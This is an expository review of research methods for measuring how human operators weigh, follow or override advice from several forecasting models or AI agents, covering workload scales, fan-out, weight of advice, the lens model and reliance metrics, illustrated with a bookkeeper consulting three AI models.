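All four forecasters tried to judge how much to trust the models. Some compared several models with other information, while others focused on particular models and made only one or two comparisons. They tended to avoid comparing models directly with each other and rarely checked how well each had done recently. Jones and Joslyn never saw them use probability products or ensembles, which are sets of forecasts showing a range of possible outcomes. Most relied on rules of thumb, such as forecasting strong southerly winds when a weather system approaches the coast.

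Jones and Joslyn then asked forecasters to complete a questionnaire after each forecast, which included rating the models' performance. They expected forecasters to work differently when they thought the models were doing badly, but the forecasters used the same sources and made the same checks. Jones and Joslyn speculate that the forecasters, who were under time pressure and repeatedly had to answer the phone, avoided whatever demanded the most working memory. The study didn't measure memory load.

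If that explanation is right, giving an operator a third model won't be enough to make her compare all three. So Jones and Joslyn built a display that does part of the comparison for the forecaster. It calculates each model's recent error and shows it as a green, yellow or red light.

Thinking aloud can miss habits so familiar that people no longer mention them. Russell and Kreahling, in *Understanding the Forecasting Process and Implications for Computing Tool Design*, combined observation with interviews at the National Weather Service offices in Greer, South Carolina, and Blacksburg, Virginia. They used hierarchical task analysis, which divides a job into subtasks and each subtask into smaller ones. They were most struck by how much the order of subtasks varied with the forecaster's preferences, the weather and the time available. Each forecaster also had preferred sources and a preferred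 sequence for getting an overview.

They found that forecasters filter the models' predictions through rules of thumb based on the models' past performance. This fits the Navy study if forecasters rely on an impression of each model's record and seldom look up the figures. That impression is likely to be selective. Russell and Kreahling observe that a forecaster remembers a badly wrong forecast for years but may never notice that their temperatures for one place run two degrees too high. Forecasts for 16 to 20 quantities over seven days, issued at least four times a day, are far too many to track from memory.

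Experience also makes eye-tracking measures harder to interpret. According to Russell and Kreahling, an experienced forecaster may need only a few data points to recognise a potential snow event, while a beginner has to examine many. Few fixations could therefore mean either neglect or expertise, so the researcher needs to know how long the operator has done the job.

Agreement among models also affects forecasters' confidence. For *Conceptualizing How Forecasters Think About and Understand Uncertainty*, Rodriguez, Correia and colleagues observed forecasters for about 20 hours, mostly at an annual severe-weather experiment in 2012, and interviewed ten. Four of the ten said their uncertainty rose when the models disagreed and fell when the models agreed. Relying on agreement in this way is reasonable only to the extent that the models' errors are independent. None of the ten could put a number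 on their uncertainty. On one day of the observations, forecasters extended a high-risk area partly because almost 600,000 people lived in Oklahoma City. A study that tracked only which models they looked at would not have recorded that reason.

An operator can also read an output attentively and misunderstand it. *Meteorologists' Interpretations of Storm-Scale Ensemble-Based Forecast Guidance* (2019) reports a survey in which 62 meteorologists answered 20 questions during a 2017 forecasting experiment. The questions were about graphics from an ensemble of forecasts that predict individual storms. On the 18 questions that could be scored, 60 to 96 per cent of answers matched the intended one. One of the hardest tasks was explaining the 70th percentile of rainfall, which is the amount that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in the ensemble don't exceed. Those who answered incorrectly often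 treated a range of possible outcomes as a single prediction and tended to focus on the worst case.

Because the three methods measure different things, researchers sometimes combine them. Argyle (2016), for example, quantitatively analyzed what information forecasters looked up and also studied how they managed uncertainty. None of this work measures each model's weight in a forecast, which researchers estimate statistically from many forecasts.

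### Workload, spare attention and awareness

The most familiar measure of effort is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes the full procedure. After a task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, where a lower number means less load. For each of the 15 possible pairs of these dimensions, they then pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a dimension is its weight, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings.

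Suppose the bookkeeper rates the six at 80, 5, 60, 30, 70 and 50, and her choices give them weights of 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1. Her score is 970/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and take a plain average, as in *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025), a study with nuclear reactor operators. The bookkeeper's plain average is 49, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

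In the disaster study, operators who controlled a swarm of drones by hand scored 71.2. When a language model drew up the plans, they scored 28.3 or 42.8, depending on whether they also gave feedback on the plans. In the table, the version with feedback has the lower score, but according to the text, feedback raised the score from 28.3 to 42.8. The study therefore shows that the operators found the language model less tiring than manual control, but not whether giving feedback on its plans added to their load.

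A low workload score can also mean that the operator has stopped paying attention. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research in which more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but reduced operators' awareness of the situation and made recovery worse when the automation failed. A workload rating therefore needs to be paired with a measure of what the operator knows about the situation.

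Some researchers ask operators to rate their own involvement and understanding. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 16 people waited while one AI agent worked, with and without a tool called Sidecar, and then rated statements from 1 to 7. With Sidecar, the median rating for feeling involved in the agent's work rose from 3.5 to 5. The median for understanding what the agent was doing rose from 4.5 to 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. People can evidently feel more involved without feeling much better informed. Neither rating measures what they actually knew.

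A freeze probe tests whether the operator has taken in what she looked at. The researcher stops the task without warning, hides the screen and asks about the task's current state. The bookkeeper might have to say which model answered no and what exemption it cited. If she can't, she probably isn't considering that exemption at that moment, even if the eye tracker recorded ten seconds on it. The main drawback is that people who expect another interruption may start memorising things they would normally ignore. A rating scale given after the task, as in the reactor study, avoids this problem, but an operator's rating won't reflect information she doesn't know she missed.

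Secondary tasks measure effort without asking the operator to judge it. The operator does a second job with whatever attention the first leaves over. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of someone who guides a robot through a wood while counting birds in the trees. If a new control screen lets her count more birds and the robot arrives no later, guiding the robot takes less of her attention. They also cite an experiment in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. With a more autonomous control scheme, the participants completed significantly more arithmetic and drove slightly better.

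The second half of that result is essential because if the bookkeeper answered more emails while reading three models' answers but got more tax questions wrong, she would only have moved her attention to the emails. The secondary task also has to compete for the same kind of attention as the main one. While reading three answers, the bookkeeper may still be able to tap her foot to a rhythm but not to read a fourth answer.

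### Whether a second source slows the first

A second source can slow the operator's processing of the first even when she answers faster overall. Suppose either of two alerts is enough to justify an answer. When both are on the screen, she can answer as soon as she has processed one of them, and the shorter of the two processing times is, on average, shorter than either alert's own average. Her mean response time may therefore improve even though each alert takes longer to process.

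The capacity coefficient corrects for this. Let S(t) be the share of trials that the operator hasn't yet answered at time t, and let H(t) = −ln S(t). For tasks where either source is sufficient,

C(t) = H(t) with both sources / (H(t) with the first alone + H(t) with the second alone)

If C(t) is 1, the operator handles each source as fast as she would without the other. If it is below 1, she is slower when handling both, and if it is above 1, she is faster.

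Suppose that with either source alone, half of the operator's trials are still unanswered after two seconds. If neither source slowed her response to the other, a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) would be unanswered with both. Suppose the actual figure is 35 per cent. She is faster than with one source, but C is ln(0.35)/ln(0.25), or 0.76, which is below 1, so the two sources interfere.

In *Workload Capacity*, Yamani and McCarley applied the capacity coefficient to people making speeded decisions with an automated aid, to find out how efficiently the person and the aid worked together and which strategies people used. They point out that mean response times mix the person's influence with the aid's. *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency* uses the same measure to examine whether a display that explains more about an automated system also takes more work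 to process. It demonstrates the method with data from one participant, so it can't show whether such displays generally slow people down.

The coefficient requires many quick trials, with each source alone and with both together, so it suits an operator who responds to alarms or short recommendations. A bookkeeper who spends eight minutes on a question won't produce enough response times. She may also need to understand all three answers before she can decide, and researchers use a different version of the formula for tasks where people must process every source.

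### How many systems one person can supervise

Effort limits how many systems one person can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich call that number fan-out and calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Then

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

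If an AI agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is (12 + 3)/3, or 5. While one agent works for 12 minutes, the operator has time to give 3 minutes to each of four others.

An operator who supervises five agents may have fewer than five working at any moment. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines fan-out as the time a robot is active divided by interaction time. The result depends on whether the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. If a coding agent works for 12 minutes of every 15 and stands idle for the other 3 while its user reads and replies, its fan-out is 12 divided by 3, or 4. On average, four of the five agents are working at any moment.

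Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without a user, by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This consistently overestimated neglect time in actual use. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots before the robots ran into dead ends. Users also didn't trust the robots to solve small problems, so they gave them shorter tasks than the robots could manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and in an experiment both commonly used formulas overestimated the fan-out people achieved. If the operator in the example checks each agent after 6 minutes instead of 12, her fan-out is 3 rather than 5, however capable the agents are.

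Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows. If this extra time raises the interaction time in the example from 3 to 4 minutes, the operator can manage 4 agents.

A researcher can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until performance stops improving, but that takes many trials. It takes fewer trials to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. Both methods fail if the task runs out of work before the operator reaches their limit, because a second robot adds nothing when one is already on its way to the only target. This also makes fan-out a poor measure for three models that answer the same question. It doesn't count the value of a second opinion, and the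 bookkeeper can't treat the answers as separate jobs, since part of her work is to compare them.

Long and colleagues measured people supervising several coding agents. They built ParallelPilot, a tool with a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to do six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes to do six others with ordinary Copilot sessions, in varying order.

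| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once (mean) | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 (mean) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising (mean) | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The developers were mostly new to running agents in parallel. In separate interviews with 14 developers with more experience, eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, close to the 3.25 in the experiment.

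These numbers don't establish a limit. The first row gives the highest number of agents at any moment, while Olsen and Wood's fan-out is an average. Almost everyone finished all six tasks with the tool, so some developers might have used more agents if there had been more to do. Keeping track of the agents became easier with the tool, but correcting them apparently did not, since the developers reported no significant improvement in their sense of control or in how well they redirected agents.

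Most importantly for an operator who has to answer for the result, the experiment didn't require anyone to review code or merge changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that it is crucial to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Review would take up much of the time spent on oversight. If the operator with five agents also spends 9 minutes checking each result, her interaction time rises from 3 minutes to 12 and her fan-out drops to 2.

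## Measuring the weight given to each source

An operator who has read three answers may let only one of them change her mind. With numerical estimates, a researcher can measure the influence of a single adviser from three numbers in the judge-adviser design: her first estimate, the advice and her final estimate. The weight of advice is

weight = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Himmelstein (2022) gives the example of someone who first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. They have moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 0.38. The weight is 0 for someone who keeps the first estimate and 1 for someone who adopts the advice.

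The formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice had been 151, the move from 150 to 152 would have given a weight of 2, and if it had been 150, the weight would be undefined. Yet advice that matches an operator's estimate may make her more confident in it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore separates changes in a person's best guess from changes in the probabilities they assign to all possible answers, and proposes a measure based on those probabilities.

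### One human adviser

Most of what researchers know about these weights comes from studies of people advised by other people. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each event, the students then saw one estimate drawn at random from those of 50 earlier students and answered again, with a bonus for accurate final answers. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had a mean below 0.5, although their advisers were about as accurate as the students themselves. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each trial, and the average of these best weights was 0.44.

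Underweighting the advice made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. Taking the advice reduced their mean error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to every weight, the difference between 0.44 and 0.27, would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. So a researcher who finds that the bookkeeper gives a model half the ideal weight shouldn't assume that this makes her answers much worse.

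The weight also depended on what the students knew and on how far the advice was from their own estimate. The half whose initial estimates were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more knowledgeable half gave near, intermediate and far advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). A single weight measured for an operator therefore depends partly on the cases in the study. If a model's advice was far from her own estimate in most of them, she will seem to trust the model less than she would on other cases.

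Yaniv proposed that people overweight their own opinion because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the adviser's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation and another, that people overrate their own judgement, and found neither adequate. Its participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining the estimates of two other people, despite identical feedback on past accuracy. The judge-adviser design may therefore understate how much weight the bookkeeper gives to models whose answers she normally reads before forming a view.

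The mean weight also varies between studies and can be higher than 0.27. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a 2023 meta-analysis that found a mean of 0.39 overall, 0.32 for low-quality advice and 0.48 for high-quality advice. It also cites a study by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners estimated patients' risk of cancer and gave a validated algorithm's estimate a mean weight of 0.54.

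Løhre and Halkjelsvik's own data come from a Norwegian television game show. A contestant estimates quantities, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and tries to come closer than the average of the viewers playing along in an app. The contestant can ask for advice three times: once from friends or family, once from celebrities and once from their home town, whose average estimate they receive. Forty-nine contestants took advice on 147 estimates and gave it a mean weight of 0.58. They asked for the advice, answered in public and could win up to about 10,000 dollars, and the questions were unusually hard. The study can't show which of these differences from the laboratory raised the weight. Like the contestants, the bookkeeper chose to seek advice, in her case from the models.

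### Choosing and averaging

The mean can also hide what people do on individual trials. Suppose one operator moves 40 per cent of the way to the advice every time, while another adopts it completely four times out of ten and ignores it the other six times. Both have a mean weight of 0.4. According to Løhre and Halkjelsvik, researchers often find three peaks in the distribution of weights, at 0, 0.5 and 1. Himmelstein therefore models each revision in two stages. The person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. A person who compromises then chooses a weight between 0 and 1.

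Soll and Larrick (2009) argued that people often try to pick the better estimate when they would do better to average. Suppose a client's turnover is 200,000 dollars and two equally good sources estimate 190,000 and 210,000. The average is exactly right, while either estimate alone is off by 10,000. If the estimates are 210,000 and 230,000, the average is off by 20,000, which is also the mean error from picking one at random. Averaging is therefore never worse than picking at random, and it is better whenever the estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth. To match averaging, someone who picks has to recognise the better estimate often enough to offset this advantage.

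Models with correlated errors are less likely to err on opposite sides of the true answer, so the bookkeeper loses less accuracy by choosing among them than Soll and Larrick's participants did by choosing between two people. Choosing may even be the better strategy if she can check a model's evidence. The researcher should report how often she chose and how often she compromised, along with the mean weight she gave each source.

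### Why one trial cannot separate two advisers

Advice from several people deserves more weight than advice from one. In Løhre and Halkjelsvik's example, someone who receives the average opinion of four independent people should give it a weight of 0.8 if they count all five opinions, including their own, equally. People do give more weight to advice from more advisers, but the increase is smaller than equal weighting requires. Fernandez Duque (2019) found weights of 0.43 for three advisers and 0.35 for one, where equal weighting would have required 0.75 and 0.5.

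A weight for the group doesn't reveal which members had the influence. Suppose the bookkeeper first estimates 100, one model gives 140, another gives 120, and her final estimate is 112. If w₁ and w₂ are the models' weights, then

40w₁ + 20w₂ = 12

She may have moved 30 per cent of the way towards the first model and ignored the second (weights of 0.3 and 0). She may also have ignored the first and moved 60 per cent of the way towards the second (0 and 0.6), or given each a weight of 0.2. The equation has infinitely many other solutions.

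A trial in which the models point in opposite directions can settle the question. Suppose she again starts at 100, the first model gives 140, the second gives 80, and she ends at 104. Now 40w₁ − 20w₂ = 4, and the only pair of weights that satisfies both equations is 0.2 and 0.2. This assumes that she used the same weights both times. Real operators vary from one case to the next, so the researcher collects many trials and fits a regression:

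final − first = b + w₁(advice₁ − first) + w₂(advice₂ − first) + error

The regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over all trials. The constant b captures any tendency to revise upwards or downwards regardless of the advice. The operator's first estimate has the remaining weight, 1 − w₁ − w₂. A third model adds one more term to the regression.

Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, used a slightly different regression on 75 people who answered 28 questions about dates. For each question, a computer made up one piece of advice near the participant's first estimate and a second piece three times as far away. They regressed each person's final estimates on the first estimates and the two pieces of advice themselves, separately for each person. The mean weights were 0.49 for the person's own estimate, 0.37 for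 the near advice and 0.16 for the far advice. People who knew less gave the far advice a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for those who knew more.

Yaniv and Milyavsky also tried a shortcut that shows why averaging the advisers first is risky. They calculated how much weight each person gave to their own estimate relative to the mean of the two advisers' estimates. Suppose someone's first estimate is 1850, the near adviser says 1856 and the far adviser says 1832, so the mean advice is 1844. If the person moves a third of the way towards the near adviser, to 1852, they have taken advice but moved further from the mean. Their weight on their own opinion comes out at 1.33, as if they had rejected the advice. In the condition where the near advice pointed towards the truth and the far advice away from it, the mean weight was 1.01. Over all the conditions it was 0.71, well above the 0.49 from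 the regression on the same people.

### When the advisers' outputs are highly correlated

The regression can separate the weights of two advisers only to the extent that their recommendations differ. If two models always give the same figure, an operator who follows the first and ignores the second produces the same data as one who does the reverse, so the researcher can estimate only the sum of the two weights.

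When the correlation is less than perfect, the weights can be estimated, but less precisely as the correlation rises. If the two recommended shifts correlate at r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated shifts, and a researcher needs more trials by the same factor to get the same precision. That means about a third more trials at r = 0.5, five times as many at 0.9 and fifty times as many at 0.99. With too few trials, one estimated weight may be far too high and the other far too low, even negative, although their sum is about right.

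Two models' outputs can be highly correlated even when their errors are independent, because accurate models will both forecast a high turnover for a large firm and a low one for a small firm. Subtracting the bookkeeper's first estimate from each output removes much of this shared variation but introduces some new shared variation, because if her estimate is much too low, both forecasts will be above it. The correlation that matters for estimating her weights therefore differs from the error correlation used to calculate the ideal weights.

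In Yaniv and Milyavsky's regression, the three predictors (the participant's own estimate, the near advice and the far advice) rose and fell together from question to question, because the questions covered 300 years of history and the advice was fairly close to the participant's own estimate. The regression accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the final estimates, but much of that was only because people didn't move events from one century to another. Yaniv and Milyavsky knew that the coefficients might be unstable and also calculated utilisation indices, which measure how much of the explained variance is lost without a given predictor. All the indices were below 0.02, because any two predictors explained nearly as much variance as all three. Among the less knowledgeable participants, the far advice had the lowest coefficient but the highest index (0.016, compared with 0.013 for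 their own estimate and 0.008 for the near advice).

The design could have supported a better estimate. The near and far advice were on the same side of the first estimate in half the questions and on opposite sides in the other half, so the recommended shifts were roughly uncorrelated. A regression on those shifts could have separated the weights given to the two advisers.

Researchers who study operators with real models have less control over the outputs. They can report one joint weight for two models that nearly always agree, or collect extra cases in which the models differ. In an experiment, they can also edit the outputs. However, extra disagreement may change the weights the researchers want to measure. Yaniv and Milyavsky cite studies in which people who saw inconsistent cues gave less weight to all of them. A bookkeeper who sees the models conflict on every second question may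 stop relying on them.

### What people do with several advisers

Fixed weights also can't describe someone who ignores advice that is too far from their own opinion. In another experiment, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 people 24 questions about dates and gave them advice from two, four or eight earlier participants. They compared simple rules to see which came closest to people's final estimates. With two advisers, the best-fitting rule was to take the median of the person's own estimate and the two pieces of advice. With four or eight, it was to discard the one or two pieces of advice furthest from the person's own estimate and average the rest, which Yaniv and Milyavsky call egocentric trimming. People also kept their first estimate unchanged in 38 to 40 per cent of cases.

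The advice helped, but people got less out of it than a simple rule would have. This table gives the mean error in years:

| Advisers | First estimate | Final estimate | Average of own estimate and advice | Median of own estimate and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4 | 51.7 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 69.6 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 40.7 | 36.9 |

With eight advisers, the median was better than the average because a few wild guesses can distort an average. Discarding outliers was therefore sensible, but people identified outliers by distance from their own guess, when distance from the other opinions was a better guide.

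If the bookkeeper trims in this way, she might give the third model a weight of 0.3 when its estimate is near her own and 0 when it is far away. A regression with fixed weights would produce a value between the two, which she never used. The researcher can let the weight change with distance or, like Yaniv and Milyavsky, compare whole rules. Even their best rule for eight advisers missed the final estimates by 29 years on average, so people evidently did not apply any of these rules consistently.

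Weights also don't measure how confident people are in the combined result. *Confidence in Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Budescu and Rantilla, 2000) models the confidence of someone who combines probability forecasts from several equally good experts. The model predicts more confidence when there are more experts and when their forecasts are closer together, and two experiments supported its main predictions. In a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Yaniv reported that people overestimate the value of agreement among correlated sources and underestimate that of conflicting independent opinions. An operator using three similar AI models could therefore give each a reasonable weight and still be far too confident in the result.

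### Judgement analysis

Judgement analysis estimates weights without asking the person for a first answer. The researcher assembles many cases, each described by the same set of cues, and the person judges every case. The researcher then runs a separate regression for each person, of their judgements on the cues, to estimate that person's policy, which is the weight they give each cue. When the person uses several AI models, each model's output is a cue, and the client's records can supply others. The method fits the bookkeeper's usual work because she reads the models' outputs before deciding anything. Unlike the judge-adviser design, it can't separate her prior opinion from the cues.

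The cues often have different units, such as dollars and probabilities, so researchers usually rescale them to a common standard deviation before comparing weights. The weights then depend on how much each cue varies in the chosen cases. A model that gives almost the same output every time will seem unimportant, even if the operator would follow it closely when it changed. For this reason, Egon Brunswik, the psychologist whose work the method is based on, wanted researchers to sample cases from the environment in which people make their judgements.

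Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between a person and something they can't observe directly. One regression predicts the judgement from the cues, and another predicts the true outcome from the same cues. The lens model equation connects the two:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The left-hand side, ra, is achievement, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them from the cues, so it measures how predictable the task is. Rs is the correlation between the person's judgements and the regression's prediction of them, and it is high if the person applies a linear policy consistently. G is the correlation between the predicted outcomes and the predicted judgements, and it is close to 1 if the person weights the cues much as the best linear prediction of the outcomes does.

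The person's regression misses part of the judgements, and the other regression misses part of the outcomes. C is the correlation between these two remainders, and the two square roots give their sizes. C will be positive if the person knows something about the outcome that the weighted cues don't capture, such as an exemption that applies only when two conditions hold together. The equation needs no cross terms because the remainder of a least-squares regression is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of its cues.

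Suppose the bookkeeper forecasts turnover from three models' outputs, and the researcher finds Re = 0.8, Rs = 0.9, G = 0.95 and C = 0.1. The first term is 0.68 and the second 0.03, so her achievement is 0.71. The equation also shows what would change it:

| Bookkeeper | Achievement |
|---|---|
| As measured | 0.71 |
| Same weights, applied with perfect consistency | 0.76 |
| Ideal weights, same inconsistency | 0.75 |
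| As measured, but with C = 0.5 | 0.81 |

Her weights are good enough that correcting them would help slightly less than applying them consistently would. A script that used her estimated weights would score 0.76, higher than she does. But if C were 0.5, the script would do worse than she does, because it would leave out whatever she knows beyond the weighted outputs.

A low Rs can result from carelessness or from a good rule that isn't linear. The researcher can tell them apart by repeating some cases without telling the forecaster. A forecaster who gives the same forecast both times is following some rule consistently. Achievement also doesn't reflect constant errors. A forecaster who is always exactly five degrees too warm has an achievement of 1, so the researcher has to report such bias separately.

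### Forecasters with computer guidance

Stewart, Moninger and colleagues (1989), in *Analysis of Expert Judgment in a Hail Forecasting Experiment*, asked meteorologists to forecast hail from limited information about storms. They compared the meteorologists with an expert system, a program that applies explicit rules, and with simple weighted sums of the storm cues. A weighted sum captured most of the meteorologists' skill and matched their forecasts closely, better than the expert system did.

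This is good evidence that weights can summarise expert judgement, but the experiment favoured the weighted sum because the meteorologists had only limited information and could add little of the knowledge that C would detect. The bookkeeper has a client's file and a phone, and so can add more.

In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), Stewart, Roebber and Bosart applied the lens model to forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Computer guidance, which is itself a forecast, was one of the cues. Forecasters were more accurate for temperature, the more predictable of the two. The main conclusion was that an expert's accuracy depends heavily on the task.

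When good guidance is among the cues, a forecaster can reach high achievement just by copying it, so the researcher has to compare the forecaster's achievement with that of the guidance alone. The forecaster's weight on the guidance is also hard to estimate, because the computer calculates the guidance partly from the same kinds of observations the forecaster sees.

### Automated aids in the lens model

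The lens model equation applies to any two judges who use the same cues, even if one is a machine. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the Fit Between Human Judgments and Automated Alerting Algorithms*, reanalysed an experiment on detecting aircraft collisions. They used a version of the equation for several judges to compare people's judgements with those of several algorithms that an automated alerting system might use. An earlier analysis had shown that the display affected performance. The lens model analysis also showed which information people relied on, and how their judgements were similar to and different from each algorithm's.

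For the bookkeeper, this comparison would replace the true turnover in the equation with one model's forecast. G would measure how similarly she and the model weight the client's records. If they agree often but G is low, their agreement may not last when the mix of clients changes. She may also be more useful as a check on that model than someone who weights the records exactly as it does.

Bisantz and Pritchett compare a person with an algorithm side by side. But when an operator receives an aid's recommendation, it becomes one of her cues, and the aid has produced it by applying its own policy to a set of cues. Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on Judgment Performance and Trust with Decision Aids*, treated the problem this way and studied how feedback about an aid affects people's judgements and their trust in it. An operator who sees both a client's records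 and a model's forecast may count the records twice, once directly and once through the model.

### Predicting a judgement without describing it

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman warned that an equation may reproduce a person's judgements without resembling the way the person made them. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different structures.

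The danger is greatest when the cues are highly correlated. Suppose three models' forecasts correlate at 0.9 across clients, and the bookkeeper copies the first model every time without opening the other two. An equation that gives all three models equal weight would predict her answers with a correlation of 0.97. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. Yaniv and Milyavsky note that equations with simple weights are often more accurate than people who have the same cues, largely because people are inconsistent.

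A stronger test uses cases where the competing accounts predict different results. If the researcher randomly changes only the second model's output and the operator's answers stay the same, that model didn't influence her answers in those cases. This test doesn't require a theory of how she thinks. The researcher can also use a record of which outputs the operator opened to correct the regression, setting the weight of any unopened output to zero.

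Some different accounts of her reasoning will still fit the same answers. If three models answer yes or no, "follow the first model unless both others disagree with it" and "count the votes" always give the same result, so no regression on her answers can distinguish them. The difference would matter if the firm replaced the first model, because an operator who had followed the old model by default might not do the same with its replacement.

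## Measuring when operators follow or override yes-or-no outputs

An operator can move her estimate part of the way towards an AI system's number, but on a yes-or-no question she can only keep her own answer or switch. The weight of advice for a single case would therefore always be 0 or 1. Researchers instead count how often operators follow or override the output, and their results differ greatly depending on which cases they include.

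Suppose the bookkeeper answers 200 registration questions in a judge-adviser experiment with one model. Her first answers are right on 140 questions, and the model's are right on 160.

| First answer | Model's answer | Cases | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | Keeps her answer in all 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer in all 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches in 24, keeps in 16 |
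| Right | Wrong | 20 | Switches in 11, keeps in 9 |

### Agreements and switches

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice. The bookkeeper's is 175 out of 200, or 87.5 per cent. She would have agreed with the model on 70 per cent of the questions without seeing its answers, so her high agreement fraction doesn't by itself show heavy reliance.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of switches to the system's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements, which leaves out cases where the operator and the system agreed from the start. Here that gives 35 out of 60, or 58 per cent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes it more loosely as the percentage of decisions that people change. On that reading, it would be 35 out of 200, or 17.5 per cent. Researchers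 who report a switch fraction should therefore also report the denominator.

Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore divide the disagreements into two groups and calculate a rate for each. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which the person switched when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which the person kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. The bookkeeper's RAIR is 24/40, or 0.60, and her RSR is 9/20, or 0.45.

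An RAIR of 0.60 does not by itself show that the bookkeeper can recognise good advice. Someone who switched on a random 60 per cent of disagreements, without reading anything, would also have an RAIR of 0.60, with an RSR of 0.40. The bookkeeper switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the model was right and 55 per cent of those where it was wrong. With so few cases, the standard error of that 5-point difference is about 14 percentage points. Random switching, whatever the rate, gives an RAIR and an RSR that add up to about 1, so the amount by which their sum exceeds 1 is a simple measure of discrimination.

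This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the prediction. The AI was 86 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers selected each person's 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight, which gave them enough cases of wrong advice.

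| | RAIR | RSR | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

Participants in the first row had a high RSR because they seldom switched, whether the advice was right (29.6 per cent of the time) or wrong (28.1 per cent). Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, the gap between the two switching rates grew to about eight points, so the explanations may have helped people tell right advice from wrong. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant and the researchers tested RAIR and RSR separately but did not test the gap.

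In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like an improvement, although they may just have made people more willing to follow the AI.

### Four outcomes of following or overriding

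When a researcher has no first answers, each decision can still go into one of four groups. In the bookkeeper's experiment, they look like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed | 144 (correct following) | 31 (overreliance) |
| She overrode | 16 (underreliance) | 9 (correct overriding) |

By this count she followed wrong advice in 31 of 40 cases, or 78 per cent. If the researcher counts only the cases where her first answer was right, she followed the wrong advice in 11 of 20, or 55 per cent. The two figures differ because she and the model made the same mistake independently in 20 cases. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies ignored the first answer and ten used RAIR and RSR, so "overreliance" can mean different things in different papers.

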